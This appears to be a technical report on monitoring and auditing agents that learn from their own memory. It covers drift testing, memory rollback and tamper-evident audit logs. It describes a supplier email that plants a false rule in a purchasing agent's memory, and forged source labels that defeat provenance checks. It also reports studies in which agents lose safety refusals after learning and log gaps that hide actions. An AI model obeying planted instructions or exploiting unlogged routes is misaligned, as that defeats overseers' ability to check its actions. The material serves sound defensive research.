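| A model reached through a supplier | The supplier | Overnight | The version name, if the supplier reports one |

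The change in the last row is easy to overlook because a company that uses a supplier's model never sees its weights. If the harness requests the model by a general name rather than a dated version, the supplier can switch that name to a newer model while the company's files stay the same. The harness therefore has to save the version name that comes back with each answer.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, study agents that change themselves. They write one round of learning as

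θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

θ stands for the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which steps or sub-agents handle a task), τ for the record of the latest task, and *r* for the feedback on it. The developer designs the update rule *f* so that the agent does better on later tasks. Unless *r* also includes information about broken rules, this process does not discourage the agent from breaking them to get good results. For the purchasing agent, *r* might include only the fact that the paper arrived.

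### A wrong lesson that confirms itself

Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves the supplier's note, orders paper on one quotation, and the paper arrives. During consolidation it writes a new entry: "Ordered paper for 8,400 euros on one quotation, delivered on time." The next search returns both entries, and the second looks like independent support for the first. After five such orders, six entries support the exemption, and all six derive from a single sentence in an email.

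*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop in a very simple form. A store starts with ten records of one figure about an invented company, and nine of them give a false figure that differs from the true one by a digit. At each step, the program draws eight records at random, asks the model for the figure and adds the answer to the store. It never deletes a record, so after 150 steps the store holds 160, almost all written by the model.

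The researchers ran this 220 times with five open models. In 173 runs, most of the final records were false, and in 39, fewer than about 31% were. Only eight runs ended in between, although an even spread would have put about 45 there. Some runs ended with 159 false records out of 160, the worst possible result because one true record could never be removed.

The model Gemma 3 27B behaved very differently in two runs, although its first input in both contained seven false records and one true one. In one run it first answered correctly and went on to write the true figure in 148 of the 150 steps. In the other it first gave the false figure, repeated it 146 times and never wrote the true one. The two runs used different invented companies, which may explain the different first answers.

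Larger models had the problem too. The researchers had predicted that fewer than half of the runs with leading models would end mostly false, but all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Models copied false records less often when they already knew the answer. With real capital cities instead of invented figures, models that saw only false records copied them 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% for those they knew best. A company's purchasing rules are more like the invented figures, since a model cannot have learned them in training.

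Checking early worked better than checking late. In another test, the researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with verified true records. When these came at the start, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% without any verified records. Even 45 verified records at the end left the share at 47%. These percentages come from only 15 runs each, but a larger test with 220 runs per schedule confirmed the order. This gives companies a reason to check an agent's new memories most closely in its first weeks, when each entry is a larger part of the store.

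As a safeguard, the program admitted only answers that agreed with the majority of its stored records. This made things worse when most of those records were false, because the program then rejected corrections. Marking where each record came from changed the outcome only when the mark was related to whether the record was true. Authority labels instead limit what a record can justify, whether or not it is true.

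The retrieval method also matters. When Chen and colleagues used a ranked search instead of random draws, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% if one of the ten starting records was false, but rose to 100% if nine were. The ranked search kept returning the same eight records, so whichever answer was most common among them remained so.

The experiment leaves out much of what protects a working agent. It has one question, no deletion and, apart from the verified records, no evidence from outside. It therefore shows that a store can become corrupted without an attacker, but not how often this happens in practice.

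### Agents that become less safe

Several groups have tested whether learning weakens an agent's safety training. Shao and colleagues tested four kinds of self-change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents given memories of harmless tasks only. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep a trained habit when their experience rewards them for dropping it. The table gives some of the results.

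| What the agent learned from | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from its own coding tasks (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Automatic changes to its workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Harmless web tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Carries out harmful web tasks | 37% | 50% |
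| Harmless web tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Carries out harmful web tasks | 17% | 23% |
| Easy mathematics problems (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, trained to use a tool | Uses the tool on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |

The first result is the most striking because the model's weights did not change. The agent worked through a set of software repairs three times and drew strategies from them, which the researchers then put into its context. With these strategies, it refused far fewer harmful requests, although its rate of successfully writing harmful code rose by a smaller amount, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

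The workflow result arose because the optimising program settled on a design that writes three drafts and then combines them into one answer. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and with harmful requests the most detailed draft was often the most dangerous.

A longer context can by itself change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. On the web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful requests in this control, compared with 37% before learning and 51% with the memories. The other four models tested this way showed much the same pattern, which is good evidence that the content of the memories caused the change.

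The rise in harmful behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 17 to 23 tasks in a set of 100, could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that harmful behaviour increased in all 21 combinations of seven models and three test sets. The researchers read the cases that had turned unsafe and found that most of the memories involved were ordinary instructions for getting something done. Retrieving more of these memories made the agent's behaviour worse. In up to 17% of the unsafe cases on the web tasks, and between 18% and 39% in a simulated household, the memory had only taught the agent the correct output format. In those cases the agent may have been willing to do the harmful task all along and only become more competent at it.

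Shao and colleagues also recorded a sudden change in a simulated customer-service agent, which handled 100 rounds of conversation and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe answers jumped. In the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. By contrast, models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually over 200 training steps.

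Han and colleagues' experiment is closer to the purchasing example because it concerns a habit rather than a harmful request. Their agents could solve problems directly, at a small cost, or use a coding tool that cost more but was more accurate. After solving easy problems without the tool, they also used it less on hard ones. For the model in the table, accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while accuracy on easy ones barely changed. For the model that the researchers had not specially trained to use the tool, accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%.

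These three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier and gave them the relevant experience directly. The results show that a few memories can override training, but the studies didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) extends the question to skills that agents write for themselves, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) surveys the subject.

### Where learning helped or did no harm

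Other experiments found no decline under some conditions. Han and colleagues had eight copies of a model play a game in which they could profit by colluding if enough of them joined in. When two or four were enough, collusion spread from round to round. When six or all eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion nearly disappeared by the third round. In a bargaining game, a model trained to keep to its assigned role did so over six rounds, while an untrained version and GPT-4.1 mini broke the role more and more often.

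Learning is also very beneficial when the feedback is reliable, as it was for TEPA after the hidden rule reversed and for the patient-records agent that stored only correct answers. The purchasing agent gets no reliable feedback about the quotation rule.

Partial remedies exist. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories only as reference and decide for itself, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks also reduce the harm, but they make the agent refuse harmless requests too often. Switching off learning would avoid these problems but also remove its benefits, so most owners will need a way to notice when an agent has changed for the worse.

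### Testing every snapshot

The standard way to detect drift is to run a fixed set of tests on every snapshot, a saved copy of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour at one moment. The company loads the snapshot into a sandbox where the ordering tool simulates orders instead of placing them. Each test starts from a fresh copy of the snapshot, and the test program discards anything the agent writes to memory during the test. Otherwise, the agent would learn from the trial orders, and the tests would change it.

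Suppose that at approval the purchasing agent correctly refused to order without a second quotation in 99% of trials, and the company wants to notice if this falls to 95%. The number of trials needed for each of the two snapshots is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.99 and *p*₂ is 0.95. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that an unchanged agent causes a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is

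*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) / 0.0016 ≈ 280

In 280 trials each, an approved agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about 3 times, and a worse one that succeeds 95% of the time would fail 14 times. Because so few failures occur, a more careful calculation shows that about 330 trials are needed to detect this difference. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more trials, about 2,300 for a fall from 99% to 98%.

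Small test sets therefore often miss small changes. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row. The ten questions that Shao and colleagues used were enough only because their agent's behaviour changed so abruptly.

A company needs fewer trials later if it tests the approved version thoroughly once. If several thousand trials have established that version's 99% success rate precisely, about 110 trials of each later snapshot are enough to check for a fall to 95%. An unchanged agent would fail four or more of the 110 by chance in about 2.5% of tests, and an agent whose rate had fallen to 95% would do so in about 81%.

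These calculations assume independent trials. Running one order 280 times breaks that assumption, and so does running 28 orders ten times each if some orders are harder than others. Chen and colleagues found that the invented company in a run affected the outcome so much that 45 runs, five on each of nine companies, gave about as much information as 12 independent ones. Comparing two versions on the same cases largely removed this effect. It is therefore best to give both snapshots the same varied set of many trial orders and compare their answers pair by pair, using McNemar's test, which counts the orders where the two answers differ.

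### Twenty weeks of tests

Repeated testing creates false alarms. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change and the company tests it every week at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking real ones seriously.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then uses a level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This requires a larger sample, and detecting the fall from 99% to 95% now takes about 540 trials per snapshot instead of 280. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with less loss of power by applying the strictest level to the strongest result and a slightly looser one to each result after that. It needs all the results together, so it suits 20 categories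 tested in one week better than tests run over 20 successive weeks. With hundreds of categories, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often more practical, because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false rather than the chance of any false alarm.

Weekly testing has no natural end, so it is awkward to divide the 5% by the number of weeks. Alpha spending, a method from clinical trials, spreads the 5% over a series of interim checks. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls from week to week and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose the agent fails 3 of 110 tests in each of three weeks. No single week reaches the weekly limit of four failures, but an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail nine or more of 330 tests less than 1% of the time.

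A company can also rerun the tests with new trials after each alarm and investigate only if the second run also fails. At the 5% level, an unchanged agent fails both runs 0.25% of the time. But if each run has 80% power, both will catch a real fall only 64% of the time.

### What a fixed test set misses

An overall pass rate can hide where the failures are. Suppose a tenth of the trial orders are below 10,000 euros. If the pass rate falls from 99% to 95%, the agent might be failing slightly more often on all orders, or it might be handling large orders as before and breaking the rule on about 41% of small ones. The supplier's note would produce the second pattern. Ten trials with small orders alone would probably reveal it, since an agent with that failure rate would fail at least two of them 96% of the time, while an unchanged agent would do so about 0.4% of the time. Reporting each category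 separately therefore works well, provided that the company corrects for the extra tests.

The test set must include the relevant categories of order. If all the trial orders were for more than 10,000 euros, the pass rate would stay at 99% for as long as the note stayed in memory. In Han and colleagues' study, a test set of easy problems would have shown almost no change while the agents got worse at hard ones. Test orders must also be realistic enough for the search to retrieve the same memories as it would for real orders. A request for "test item 7" might never retrieve a note about a paper supplier.

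Averages can mislead in another way if a company runs many copies of an agent, each with its own memory. In the 220 runs by Chen and colleagues, only 8.2% had a share of false records close to the average, because nearly all the runs ended with either almost no false records or almost nothing else. A company with 100 copies and an average pass rate of 95% might have 95 agents that always pass and five that always fail, and it would need to test each copy separately to find them.

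A fixed test set also goes out of date as the company's rules change and some old answers become wrong. Developers who keep adjusting the agent until it passes will eventually fit it to the tests. A common compromise is to keep one part fixed for comparison, refresh another regularly and hide a third from the developers. If a single refund can change an agent's behaviour, a weekly test may catch the change six days late. It therefore makes sense to test after every harness release or model change as well, and after any new memory entry that would loosen a rule.

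### Going back to an earlier memory

If the agent fails a test, the company may want to restore its memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for this, based on the version control that programmers use to keep every past state of their code. Whenever the agent writes to memory, the system logs the event, saves a copy of the whole memory as a new version and marks that version as current. To restore an earlier version, it loads the saved copy and marks that version as current instead. The agent can then read only what was in memory at that point.

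Restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory works much better than telling the model to ignore what it learned later. With Llama 3.1 8B on one set of long conversations, the instruction alone scored 2.3% on questions about the earlier state, searching the full memory for relevant entries scored 28.9%, and restoring a version scored 36.1%. On a second set, the scores were 0.8%, 35.5% and 53.8%, in the same order. All these scores are low, partly because the test models are small and partly because the system often restored the wrong version.

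Users of ChronoMem can ask for a version in ordinary language, for example "undo the update about the Paris trip". The program searches short descriptions of the changes and picks the closest match. It chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time on the first set and 33.4% on the second, and came close to the right version in 31.2% and 58.0% of cases. A company investigating a fault should therefore request the version by its identifier instead of describing it.

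Drift tests can find the first snapshot in which a fault appears. Suppose the company has a snapshot of the purchasing agent for each of the 42 days since it read the supplier's email. The company tests the middle one. If it passes, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault was already there. Repeating the test on the remaining half finds the first faulty snapshot in at most six rounds. The method assumes that the agent did not recover and fail again, and each round needs enough trials for a reliable verdict.

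Restoring the whole memory to the day before the email would remove the false exemption and every later entry it led to, including the order records that seemed to confirm it. It would also delete six weeks of sound notes on prices and delivery times. Google's commercial memory service lets users restore single entries, which would keep the sound notes but leave the false confirmations in place. With complete lineage records, the company could remove the false exemption and everything that depended on it while keeping the rest.

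Restoring an earlier version of the memory can also destroy evidence. ChronoMem deletes all versions after the one it restores, which would include the memory the agent had when it placed the 8,400-euro order. The company should copy those versions elsewhere before restoring. Su and colleagues leave branching histories, which could keep both lines of development, to future work. ChronoMem also does not undo outside effects, so the order would stand.

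Another design, Brady's Springdrift system, avoids deletion by never overwriting records in normal operation. It works out the current state by replaying a log of every change, kept in a standard version-control program that makes regular copies. An operator can trace any stored fact to the cycle in which the agent created it. Brady reports on one agent that worked for one person over 23 days. This shows that the design is workable, but not how it performs when many users write at once. Su and colleagues did not test heavy simultaneous use either.

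Saving a complete copy of an agent's memory with every write takes fairly little space. A 2-megabyte memory with 50 writes a day produces 100 megabytes of copies a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, and storing only the differences would take far less. But when a user asks the company to erase something, the company has to delete it from the old copies too.

Restoring the memory brings back only one of the six layers. The agent would read the old notes using today's harness and whatever model the supplier now provides, and it might handle them differently than it did six weeks ago. A company that wants to return to the agent it approved must also have kept the matching instructions, tools and harness version, and the supplier must still offer the old model.

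## What an audit record has to contain

A snapshot preserves an agent at one moment. To find out what the agent read, did and changed between one snapshot and the next, an auditor needs the audit record, which is the stored evidence used to check the agent's actions later. Most companies already keep logs of some kind. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

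| Condition | The auditor's question | How the purchasing agent's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a call to the ordering tool but not the supplier or the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier attempt that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | It has no field for exceptions that a manager granted |
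| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that ordered but not whoever gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | An administrator could edit an entry without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure coverage (whether evidence exists) separately from fidelity (whether it is good enough to use). A log that lists all of 100 orders but records only two of the five details an auditor needs for each has full coverage and 40% fidelity. A company that checks only coverage could accept a log that lacks most of the details an auditor needs.

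Any of the five conditions can fail on its own, but without integrity the other four are worth little, because someone may have altered the entries that seem to satisfy them. The company sets the passing thresholds. The definition applies only to a stated list of rules, so the same agent might be auditable for purchasing rules but not for privacy rules. A program must also be able to check the rules, as it can with "this tool needs prior approval". The framework is little help with a rule like "treat suppliers fairly".

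### One missing field

Suppose company policy lets a manager waive the second quotation, and the purchasing agent's log has 40,000 entries for the six weeks before the 8,400-euro order. The log shows the order, the amount and the single quotation on file, but it has no field for waivers. An auditor who searches for a waiver and finds none cannot tell whether no manager granted one, or a manager did and the harness never recorded it.

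Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable because the log lacks the information to tell. They prove that a rule is undecidable, however many entries the log has, if it depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule.

The proposition treats every field as necessary in every case, which is slightly too strict for a rule with an exception. If two quotations had been on file, the log would have proved compliance without mentioning waivers. Nearly all orders have two quotations, so the gap doesn't show up in routine checks, only when an auditor looks into a suspicious order.

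The harness could close this gap by writing "waiver: none" on every order without a waiver. The same ambiguity affects whole phases of a task. If a log contains no retry, the agent may not have retried, or the harness may not have logged it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem open.

### Recording state where it moves

These conditions don't specify which fields a harness should write. Shah and Kathrotia start from three ways an agent's state goes wrong: the harness may let in unchecked content, lose something while rewriting text, or restore an earlier state incompletely. These errors happen when state moves between the agent's stores, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write a record at each of eight kinds of transfer.

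| Transfer | What the record holds | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, and a hash of each piece of text | An instruction hidden in an email |
| Context assembly | Hashes of the rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories | A rule that no code enforces |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript | A lost instruction |
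| Memory write | Source text, authority label and writer | An unverified claim in memory |
| Consolidation | Source entries, authority label, and entries replaced or revoked | A claim that gained authority |
| Action | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval and how often it has been used | A second order on one approval |
| Rollback | Snapshots restored, server cache in use, and outside effects that still stand | An abandoned attempt that still affects the model |
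| Delegation | Task, permissions and labels passed on, and the result | A sub-agent with too many permissions |

All eight records share one format. Each gives the time, the step, who acted and under which approval, identifiers for the input and output text, and the checks that the harness ran. The full text stays in a separate store, and the record points to it.

The identifiers let an auditor trace the 8,400-euro order back to the supplier's email by reading four records out of thousands. The order's action record lists the supplier's note among the inputs, and the context-assembly record shows that the note came from persistent memory. The memory-write record from six weeks earlier gives the supplier's email as the source, and the observation record labels that email as untrusted.

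This works only if the harness determines each source itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A supplier could try the same by putting "source: company purchasing policy" in an email. The harness avoids this by taking the source from the tool call it issued and ignoring any source named in the returned text. An attacker might still flood the harness with events or steer the agent towards a route that the harness does not log, and Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open.

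The records average about 524 bytes. A run with a thousand transfers produces roughly half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte, not counting the full text. Writing most kinds of record took 12 to 22 microseconds at the median, but writing a compaction record took 82 because the program compares the text before and after. For agents that work from screenshots, archiving the images from a thousand transfers can take gigabytes.

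### A test on built-in faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 constructed runs. Half were harmless, although they included approvals, compactions and rollbacks. The other half had 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault: injected instructions with a forged source, constraints dropped in compaction, memories that gained authority, approvals reused after a rollback, rollbacks that left the server's cache in place, and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions.

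| What the auditor had | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| A log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard tracing followed the generative-AI format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. That format has no lasting record of approvals, so the tracing flagged many privileged actions that a user had approved. The tool log raised no false alarms but missed 100 of the 120 faults. Ordinary code run on the transfer records missed ten, all cases in which a summary had reworded a constraint. The full set of checks missed two.

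The researchers chose the faults, and their record has a field for each one. Detecting 98.3% of them is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but very little evidence of how many real failures would fall into these six groups. The purchasing agent's pessimistic forecast about the second quotation, for instance, belongs to none of them. The researchers also constructed the harmless runs. Zero false alarms in 120 runs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%, which would produce some 25 false alarms for every fault if one real run in a thousand were faulty. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that tests with live models in production are still to come.

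Their test of what each field contributes is more informative because the researchers removed one group of fields at a time and kept the faults the same. Without lineage, the links between inputs and outputs, the program identified the faulty step in 48.3% of the faulty runs. That share was 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. The shares depend on the mix of faults, but a company that can adopt only part of the scheme has some reason to begin with lineage.

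### Chaining and signing the entries

An auditor also has to know that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it. Nian and colleagues grade this protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the entry before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is an entry, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the hash of the previous entry, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing one character in the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

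Suppose the first entry records that the agent read the supplier's email, the second that it wrote the note, and the third that it placed the order. If someone later edits the first entry so that the email appears to come from the purchasing department, *h*<sub>1</sub> no longer matches, and neither do *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>, which depend on it. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at the edited entry. This works only if the harness writes every entry in one fixed format, because 8400 and 8400.0 are the same amount but have different hashes.

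The end of the chain is vulnerable because no later hash covers the last entry. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the chain revealed altered entries and forged signatures but did not reveal that entries had been deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Anyone who controls the whole file can change an early entry and recompute every hash after it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source log for agents that anybody can check without a key or the vendor's permission. This helps customers, but if a chain relies on hashes alone, the vendor can also rebuild it without a key.

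When the harness signs entries with a private key, an auditor can verify them with the matching public key, and an intruder who can edit the file but lacks the private key cannot produce valid entries. A company that holds its own key can still sign a rewritten log. Even the highest of Nian and colleagues' levels is therefore weak protection against a dishonest operator, whom Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their threat model. For this reason, *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026), a draft internet standard, objects to operator-controlled logs and calls for evidence that others can verify without the operator's cooperation.

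### An outside witness

The usual safeguard is to deposit a hash of the log, at regular intervals, somewhere the operator cannot alter it. Depositing every entry's hash would be expensive, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups entries into batches of 100. The program hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. To prove that an order was in the batch, the company hands over the order's entry and seven other hashes, from which an auditor can recompute the root without seeing the other 99 entries. The system also combines each root with the root of the previous batch, so that a missing batch is noticeable, and publishes the combined root on a public blockchain.

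The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different logs to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

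The chain missed changes to the last entry, but the batch's stored hashes caught them. Only published roots exposed the last kind of tampering, in which a company shows its auditor one log and a supplier another. Each log can be internally consistent, so only a comparison with an outside copy reveals that one is false.

Publication protects only entries written before an intruder takes control of the machine. After that, the intruder can have the harness record false entries and sign them correctly. At one action per second, a batch of 100 also leaves up to 100 seconds of history unpublished. Smaller batches shorten this window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work and assumed the prices. They estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 actions on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum would cost about $2.30 in batches of 100 and $23 in batches of ten.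 On Ethereum itself, the larger batches would cost about $6,900.

Many companies don't need a blockchain. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten sufficient. Two firms that agree in advance on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a shared public log, which may be cheaper. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust. The researchers compared these alternatives only in theory, without building them.

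### Entries that nobody wrote

A chain proves that nobody altered its entries, but not that the harness recorded everything that happened, because a chain built without an entry for some event is just as valid as a complete one. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their goals.

Entries can go missing by accident when several programs write to one log at the same time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message when two programs were writing, and 31.32% when eight were. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by sending all entries through a single writer. Entries can also go missing because an action bypassed the logging code or somebody switched that code off.

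Publishing hashes does not reveal events the harness never logged, since the outside witness receives only what the harness logged. The supplier and the bank, however, keep their own records of orders and payments, and comparing these with the log would reveal a missing order. But neither sees the agent write a note to its memory or shorten its context, so outsiders are least able to notice when the entries that would explain the 8,400-euro order are missing.

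The harness can make some gaps visible by writing an entry before and after each step, so that a step with no closing entry stands out. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the logging code in a protected part of the processor, which can issue a signed statement of which program is running. An auditor could then compare that program with a published version and would not have to take the company's word that all calls passed through it. The researchers leave this to future work and note that someone might steal the signing key or find a route outside the protected area.

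### Three systems compared

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that sits between the model's request and the tool. It holds each call, scans the arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, checks them against the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It adds every decision to a signed hash chain. Agent Flight Recorder concentrates on the record and does not block anything. Brady's Springdrift, whose log of changes also serves as the agent's memory, is the only one of the three with a published history of continuous use.

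| | AEGIS | Agent Flight Recorder | Springdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Tool calls, decisions on them and human reviews | Tool calls with their checks, approvals, effects, sources and code versions | Model calls, tool calls, safety decisions, delegations and changes to memory |
| Protection | Hash chain and signatures | Hash chain, batches and published roots | Append-only files with periodic backups in Git, a version-control program |
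| Evidence | 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls | Synthetic logs and 38 events from real coding runs | One agent working for one operator over 23 days |

AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, which is negligible next to a model call of one second or more. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers compiled and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that contained "or" conditions. These figures measure only the firewall, as the published evaluation did not include attempts to falsify the log. AEGIS neither checks nor records calls made outside its client library. Yuan and Zhao also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, which relies on the AEGIS results to argue that auditable control points are practical, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

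Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per entry. AEGIS took much longer, mainly because its figure includes a network round trip and the scan. A plain log took 20 microseconds in the same test, so the structure and protection added less than 30. The structure also makes the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers wrote the test questions themselves and compared their system with plain text search, so a company with a mature logging product should expect a smaller gain.

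Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Its designers argue that the form of this reasoning varies between providers, that it may be confidential and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. A harness can log what it retrieved and what the model wrote afterwards, but not how one influenced the other. Written reasoning still gives an auditor leads to follow, even when it misstates why the agent acted. Where the contract permits, it is better to keep the reasoning in encrypted storage and mark it as the model's own account.

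Springdrift has the weakest protection against tampering and the most realistic evidence. Its log grew to 24,035 entries and 41 megabytes of files over 19 days of actual operation. Brady reconstructs one 56-second cycle, with six model calls and five tool calls, from the files alone. The log also records refusals. Of 4,835 safety checks, 1,208 ended in a rejection and 594 in a demand for changes, a high share that Brady attributes to the tuning of the system during development. The files themselves have no protection against editing. Git links its saved states by hashes, but only when it makes a backup, so it cannot reveal an edit made between two backups. An operator who controls every copy could rewrite the history.

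Shah and Kathrotia point out that neither AEGIS nor Agent Flight Recorder records compaction, consolidation or the state of the model server. Agent Flight Recorder could show that the supplier's note was among the sources for the order, but not when the note lost its connection with the supplier.

### What tracing standards leave out

A company that buys a monitoring product will probably get traces in OpenTelemetry's format or something similar. According to Shah and Kathrotia, such traces record times, component roles and tool call identifiers, but leave out trust labels, constraints lost in compaction, the lineage of memories, how many times an approval has been used, and the link between a snapshot and the server's cache. They suggest sending the records they propose through the same tracing software, so a company could add the missing fields without replacing its existing software.

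A company cannot assume that it has an audit log because its tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Several projects add a logging layer around MCP. *Governed MCP* (2026) passes every tool call through six checks and adds each decision to a hash chain, which takes less than a microsecond. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer that keeps an append-only, hash-chained log of every call.

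Even a perfect log at the protocol would record only tool calls, because compaction, rollback and most memory writes happen inside the harness and never cross it. The tool log in Shah and Kathrotia's test had the same gap.

Auditing standards are at an early stage. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention a draft format for agent logs that includes hash chains but no batching or outside publication. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems but does not prescribe protection against tampering. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on agent traces and found few reports of tamper-evident records and no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance.

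### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects and keeps evidence, rather than as a sixth condition. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The paper proposes encrypting individual fields, limiting access to stated purposes and managing how long the company keeps the log.

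The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If a log permits no deletion, such a request cannot be met without breaking that rule, as *Always-On Agents* observes. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), companies tend to keep everything because the GDPR lets them use logs as evidence that they comply, although logging is itself data processing that the regulation covers. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. The paper advises companies to keep erased data out of their logs, record only what is essential and set an expiry date.

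The first piece of advice is hard for an agent's harness to follow, because it cannot predict which data somebody will ask the company to erase. Several designs therefore keep the text outside the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which checks and logs an agent's tool calls, the chain covers hashes of the content and the decisions on it, and the content sits in encrypted columns. Once a record passes its retention period, the program clears those columns, marks the row and adds an entry about the clearing to the chain. The chain still passes verification, so the company can prove that the agent made a call and what the check decided, but it cannot recover the text.

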